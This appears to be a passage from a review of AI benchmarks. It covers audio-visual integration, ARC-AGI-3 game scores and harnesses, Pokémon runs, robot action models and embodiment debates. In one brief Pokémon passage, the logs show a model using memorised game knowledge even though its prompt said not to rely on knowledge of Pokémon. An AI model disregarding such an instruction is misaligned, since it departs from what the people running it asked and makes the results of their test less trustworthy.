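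The method also worked on everyday videos from another dataset, where the share of answers that followed the sound rose by 18 points. On AVHBench, which tests whether models report sounds that aren't there, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 67.7%, and to 73.2% after further reinforcement learning. That was the largest gain among the seven methods Ma and Lin compared, but their model started with the lowest score, and five of the six other methods finished higher, at 75.8% to 83.4%. AVHBench is also a fairly mild test of the picture's influence. Selvakumar and colleagues report that models scored 75.6% with the supposedly misleading picture and 73.0% without a picture.

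Retraining can also damage other abilities. When Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni to imitate correct answers, its synchronisation score rose to 76.1%, but its score on Video-MME, a general video test, fell from 69.2% to 43.8%. Training it to prefer the better of two answers raised the synchronisation score further, and its Video-MME score was 70.1%.

### Newer models

The studies of models' internals and the repair by Ma and Lin all used fairly small open models. The best model in both XModBench and AVI-Bench was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also well behind the current generation. More recently, in November 2026, Hu and colleagues tested 24 models on 1,027 new questions about 392 videos. They filtered out questions that models could answer from text, sound or picture alone. Models had to answer each question and identify when the evidence for their answer appeared in the picture and on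 the soundtrack.

The strict score for a question is

s × min(IoU_audio, IoU_visual),

where s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. IoU is the time that the model's intervals share with the annotators', divided by the total time that either covers. Suppose annotators place the crash between seconds 4 and 6, and the model places it between 5 and 8. The intervals share one second and together cover four, so the audio IoU is 0.25. Even if the model marks the falling plate perfectly, it gets only 0.25 for the question.

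| | Correct answers | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.4% | 35.1% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 56.8% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni (Instruct) | 25.2% | 0.4% |

Human experts had a strict score of 94.3%, which means they answered nearly every question correctly and marked almost the same times as the annotators.

Gemini often pointed to roughly the right moments but marked their boundaries badly, so the gap between its two scores doesn't mean that it guessed more than half of its correct answers. A more lenient score counts a piece of evidence as found if the model's interval touches it at all. Gemini got 70.8% on that measure, so when its answer was right, it had found 89% of the evidence on average. The lenient score is too generous, though, because a model could do well on it by marking the whole video. The models also received only one frame per second, which makes it hard to time short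 visual events.

The hardest questions involve evidence from several moments or several steps of reasoning. Gemini answered 79.1% of them correctly, but its strict score was only 12.3%. It may have used the evidence without being able to report when it occurred, or it may have found the answers some other way. Cutting the marked moments out of the videos would help distinguish these explanations. If Gemini's accuracy stayed near 79%, it couldn't have been relying on those moments.

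*Omni2Web* (2026) provides better evidence that newer models can relate sound and picture. In this test, models build websites from recordings and must match what the speaker says to where the cursor is at that moment. For example, if someone says "make this bigger" while pointing at a heading, a model couldn't identify the heading from the transcript alone. On one measure, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 18.2 with only a transcript and 47.5 with the full recording.

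That gain could come simply from seeing the page. In a second experiment, the researchers changed only the timing, moving the sound five seconds earlier or later on 300 of the tasks. Gemini's score fell by 11.7 points and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus's by 13.7. If the models had processed speech and picture separately, the shift should have made little difference, so a general inability to combine sight and sound probably doesn't explain these newer models' failures.

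This result is consistent with Gemini 3.1 Pro's poor performance when Wen and colleagues asked it about shifted sound. A model can use timing to work out what a speaker is pointing at without being able to report that a soundtrack is late. The two tests also used different models, and five seconds is a larger shift than most shifts in the earlier test.

OpenAI's models are largely missing from this research. Wang and colleagues left them out of XModBench because OpenAI's interface for developers didn't accept sound and pictures in the same query. None of these studies reports results for GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

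## Acting in games and in the physical world

Most of the tests so far measure one ability at a time. A PDDL task gives the model a complete description of the situation, and a question about a video requires no action. But someone playing an unfamiliar video game has to work out what is on the screen, choose a move, and interpret the result before choosing the next one, and a robot has to do the same while handling physical objects that can slip.

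### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces 135 small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but has to discover what these actions do and what counts as winning. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that general knowledge would be of little use.

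The score rewards economy. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a actions, its score for the level is

s = min(1.15, h/a)².

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on a level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, level 1 is worth 1/15 of the score and level 5 is worth 5/15. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions as the baseline on those levels, it scores 10%.

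When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. According to ARC Prize's results page, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in early July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later, and GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September. GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November.

ARC Prize describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people beat each one. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public each had one attempt at a selection of games. On the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) were successful. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. The scoring baseline is roughly the median number of actions among players who completed the level. Given that baseline and the completion rates, hardly anyone would score 100% across all the games.

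According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The best models are now better than most people at these games.

### How much the outside software helps

The score also depends on the harness, the program that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. ARC Prize uses two. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. Neither harness gives hints about the games, and by default ARC Prize doesn't let models run code.

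Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports recent scores with the Standard harness, which are the fairest for comparing companies.

| Model (2026) | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize's results page doesn't name the harness behind the 97.7%, but it is presumably the Provider Adapter.)

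The gap between the columns seems to be mostly due to memory. A player who forgets what a key did has to use another action to press it again. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game with two settings enabled, retained reasoning and condensed conversations. No leading model had previously got past the first level, while eight of 11 people had finished the game. Letting a model remember its reasoning seems fair, since people remember theirs. The result means that some of the poor scores in spring and summer were caused by forgetting, though they looked like failures of planning.

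Other harnesses supply a strategy. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95%. This gain is slightly inflated because the researchers took games with scores below 80, reran them at a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. But the 25 games have 183 levels (*Schema*, 2026), so a few lucky levels can't explain the gain.

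Such a program is a world model in code, which the system builds while it plays. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra did something similar without that harness. ARC Prize found that the model turned a game's mechanics into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. This is some of the best evidence that a model can learn what actions do and plan with that knowledge, instead of relying on rules it was given.

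Much smaller systems can also do well with specialised software. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran an open model on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tested guesses with short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's Standard score, but the games were different. ARC Prize's launch paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones used for official scores, while its later testing policy describes them as harder.

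The rise from 8% to nearly 100% in two months may also partly reflect practice on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that developers had trained models, deliberately or not, on puzzles like those in earlier versions of the test. For example, Gemini 3 translated numbers into the correct colours although the prompt never explained the code. A developer could also generate thousands of new grid games for practice. A model trained on them would still have to discover the rules of the official games, but it would already be good at exploring grids. The scores are therefore strong evidence about learning new rules in this format, but weaker evidence about other tasks, such as learning to use an unfamiliar machine.

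### Pokémon and memorised walkthroughs

Pokémon games are much longer. The player explores towns and caves, trains a team of creatures and solves puzzles over thousands of decisions, sometimes returning hours later for an item that seemed unimportant. The games' fame is a problem for testing, though, because many walkthroughs are available online.

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, timed human players and AI models up to the first major opponent in Pokémon Emerald. Average human players took 1 hour 22 minutes, and the best speedrunner took 18 minutes. The fastest model in the organisers' own tests, Gemini 3 Flash, took about 2 hours 24 minutes. It used a harness with a route-finding program, a store of knowledge, and separate agents for battles and puzzles. Without an elaborate harness, no leading model made real progress. Time is an imperfect measure of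 planning. Gemini 3 Flash finished sooner than Gemini 3 Pro because it responded faster, even though it needed more actions.

The harnesses have since become simpler. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 with tools for zooming in and storing screenshots. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it reported that the model had beaten Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots. This was a company demonstration, and Anthropic didn't publish the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts.

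The blogger qingze independently tested the first part of the claim in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. Each turn, Fable 5 got one screenshot and its own notes, and it could only press buttons or rewrite the notes. It won its first badge after 1,785 turns, and the run to that point cost $65.40. So Fable 5 can play from the picture alone, at least as far as the first badge.

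But the logs also show that the model was recalling the game. After choosing its first creature, it correctly predicted which one its rival would pick. It wrote down an errand 141 turns before the errand came up in the game, although its prompt included an instruction not to rely on knowledge of Pokémon. Such recall supplies many of the subgoals that a new player would have to work out. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten FireRed, yet its official ARC-AGI-3 score was under 8%. Differences in memory settings may explain part of that contrast, but the familiar plot probably explains some too.

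In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze set up a cleaner test by moving Fable 5 to a fan-made Pokémon game released in January 2026. The menus and battles are familiar, but the model can't recall the map from memory. Comparing progress in the old and new games under the same harness would show how much the walkthroughs help.

### Failing to see or failing to plan?

Before Opus 4.7, Claude models got stuck for months in a cave called Victory Road, where the player has to push boulders onto switches. *a year late claude finally beats pokemon* attributes this mostly to vision, because Opus 4.5 and 4.6 couldn't see the switches and Opus 4.7 could. A commenter who had watched the runs disagreed, writing that Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed the odd-looking tile but dismissed it as decoration and pushed boulders around at random. If so, the model sometimes saw the switch but didn't work out what it was for.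 Even Opus 4.7 needed nearly a day before it kept pushing one boulder left, although its notes recorded a switch in that direction.

Presenting the same puzzle as text and as an image can separate failures to read the image from failures to solve the puzzle. Researchers give a model a list of what is in each square, then a picture of the same board. They also ask it to describe the picture without solving the puzzle. If it describes a share r of the pictures correctly and solves a share A of the puzzles from text, and the two kinds of error are independent, it should solve about r × A of the puzzles from pictures. The three models below are imaginary.

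| Solved from text | Pictures described correctly | Expected from pictures | Actually solved from pictures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 40% | 40% | Seeing |
| 80% | 95% | 76% | 40% | Using what it sees |
| 30% | 95% | 29% | 29% | Solving |

The second model can describe the board and can solve the puzzle, but it doesn't combine the two abilities. Asking it to write out the board before it plans might help. This would not help the first model, which would write out the board incorrectly.

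However, presenting a task as text can itself affect the score. When a model reads a grid row by row, two squares that touch vertically can be dozens of tokens apart. The models in *SokoBench* failed on corridors because they miscounted characters. A low score on a text version may therefore also reflect a failure of perception.

*Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on simple grid puzzles, presented as text and as images. The models had to state the rule as well as draw the answer. Accuracy fell sharply with images, but the models often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it, so grading only the drawings would have underestimated how much they understood. Later models such as Fable 5 interpret images much better than the 2025 models tested.

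The ARC Prize Foundation tried to rule out poor perception in another way, by keeping the format of the games the same and adding a harness with a strategy. On a variant of one game, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, so the model must have been able to read the grid. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. The foundation concludes that perception is not what limits models on ARC-AGI-3. The evidence is convincing for the first game, but it doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 could perceive the second game correctly. Asking the model to describe a few frames of that game would have been an easy extra check.

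### From a camera image to a movement

A robot must be able to physically carry out the next step as well as choose it. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which usually starts as a model of images and text. Developers then train it on recordings of people operating robots, so that it learns to predict the operator's next movement from the camera images, an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", and often the positions of the robot's joints.

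Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, outputs movements as if they were text. It divides the range of each kind of movement into 256 numbered steps and outputs the number of the step it chooses. If the gripper can move up to 5 cm left or right at a time, each step is about 0.4 mm wide, and a movement of 2 cm to the right is step 179. The model outputs one number for each of three directions and three rotations, and another for how far to open the gripper.

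π₀, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2024, outputs 50 movements together. It starts with a list A of random numbers and improves it in ten rounds:

A ← A + 0.1 × v(A, o, t),

where o stands for the images, instruction and joint positions, t is the share of the rounds already completed, and v is the network's estimate of how to change the list to make it more like a recorded movement. At 50 movements per second, the result covers one second.

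Neither model compares possible futures before it moves, and neither does Dreamer 4 when it plays Minecraft. Any planning has to happen inside the network or in a separate part of the system.

Developers often use a large, slow model to direct a small, fast one, partly because a large model can be too slow to control a robot alone. The largest version of RT-2 chose only one to three actions per second, and a cup that slips out of a gripper falls about 1.2 metres in half a second. In Helix, which the company Figure described in 2025, a model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times per second. It passes a list of numbers to a network with 80 million parameters, which adjusts the joints 200 times per second. In other systems, the large model writes the next subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate".

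This arrangement lets the robot react quickly and still use the large model's knowledge. But the fast network can't correct a bad subtask. If the large model mistakes a full dishwasher for an empty one, better control of the arm won't help. Researchers should therefore record a robot's failures separately for each level, much as they would use a written plan to separate the causes of failure in a coding agent.

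Figure's video of two robots putting away groceries is a company demonstration. It shows that the robots could do the job at least once, but not how often they failed. Independent tests matter because a robot can seem to follow an instruction when it only recognises the usual arrangement of objects, as one vision-language-action model did in experiments by Xie and Alanwar.

### What touch adds

Cameras are least useful at the moment of contact, when the gripper often hides the object. If a robot is pushing a plug into a socket and is half a millimetre too far left, the camera image looks almost the same as it would if the plug were aligned. But the plug meets resistance on one side, which a force sensor in the robot's wrist can detect.

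An early test, *The Feeling of Success* (Calandra, Owens and colleagues, 2017), recorded more than 9,000 attempts to grasp objects and trained networks on sight, touch or both to predict whether a grasp would hold. Adding touch improved the predictions substantially.

*ForceVLA* (2025) added force readings to a VLA based on π₀ and tested it on tasks that involve a lot of contact, such as inserting a plug. Average success was about 23 percentage points higher than for comparable models based on π₀, and success at inserting plugs reached 80%. This is good evidence that force sensing helps with such tasks, but touch may not help as much with carrying a box across a room, where sight supplies most of the information the robot needs.

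A higher success rate also doesn't show how the robot uses the new sense. Researchers could test this with a control already used for video and sound, replacing the force readings during one trial with readings from another. A robot that relies on touch should then start correcting errors that aren't there. It should also rely on touch less when the sensor becomes noisy, as people do when they judge the height of a block.

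### Long household tasks

The BEHAVIOR challenge tests whether these abilities work together over several minutes. In the 2025 edition, a simulated robot had to do 50 household tasks, which involved moving between rooms, opening cupboards and handling many objects. The organisers supplied 10,000 recordings of people doing the tasks by remote control. They describe each goal as a set of facts that must be true at the end, as in PDDL, and give partial credit for each one that is.

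The winning system, based on a VLA from Physical Intelligence, scored about 26%. Scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks, such as putting away two of four plates, so this isn't the share of tasks it completed. The result dates from the end of 2025, and progress in other areas since then has been too fast to treat it as a current limit.

A low score is unsurprising for tasks with many stages, because errors compound. Recovering from mistakes would help, but recordings of skilled operators, like the shortest routes in the taxi experiment, contain few mistakes to recover from.

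The recordings also show that people could finish the tasks using the simulated body, so the weakness was in the control system, not the body. A physical robot's body may not be good enough, but researchers can check by having a person operate it. If that person can't load the dishwasher using the robot's cameras and gripper, a better planner won't be able to either.

### Does intelligence have to begin with interaction?

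Benjamin Spiegel would not expect larger VLAs to solve the problem. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a 2025 essay in The Gradient, Spiegel argues that researchers scaled up today's models because they ran well on existing hardware, not because they were a thoughtful solution to the problem of intelligence. In Spiegel's view, adding more modalities produces a system that only appears general and will fail, at least in the near term, at sensorimotor reasoning, planning movements and coordinating with people. Spiegel wants researchers to start with a body that interacts with its surroundings, and to let the separate handling of images, sound or words emerge from that interaction.

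LeCun makes a related case by comparing machines with animals and people. No robot moves around a cluttered room as well as a cat, which has no language. A ten-year-old can clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher the first time someone asks, and a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice.

These comparisons are good evidence that fluent language is neither necessary nor sufficient for physical skill, but they are less helpful for identifying what is missing. A 17-year-old learner driver has been awake for roughly 100,000 hours, mostly spent watching things move and moving among them. V-JEPA 2 had ten times as many hours of video and a little robot data, yet learned only simple grasping and placing. The amount of watching therefore doesn't seem to be the main difference. The learner driver had also spent those years choosing actions and finding out their effects,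 which fits Spiegel's argument.

One reply is that robots have too little data. The roboticist Ken Goldberg wrote in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. π₀ learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data, which is a little over a year. If data is the problem, present designs should keep improving as companies put more robots to work and collect more data. Spiegel's diagnosis would look more plausible if success rates levelled off despite much more data. The two explanations partly overlap, because interaction also produces data.

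Another reply is that robots are also limited by their hardware. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while a typical force sensor in a robot's wrist outputs six numbers, and no training method can recover information that a robot's sensors never collect. A cat also has a flexible spine and fast muscles, so comparing it with a robot compares their bodies as well as their minds.

Hendrycks and colleagues, in their definition of AGI, deny that general intelligence needs a body. People who have never been able to move their limbs can study mathematics and plan their lives. This is a strong objection to requiring movement, but a weaker one to requiring interaction, since these people still ask questions, make choices and see the results.

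ARC-AGI-3 shows the same distinction between interacting and having a body, this time in machines. A reader of Spiegel's essay compared language models to a person in a sealed box who receives only text on a screen. GPT-6 Astra is in much the same position when it plays these games, except that it can act and observe what happens. It has no body and comes from the tradition that Spiegel rejects, yet it learns unfamiliar rules with fewer actions than most people. That kind of learning evidently doesn't require a body, though it may well require interaction.
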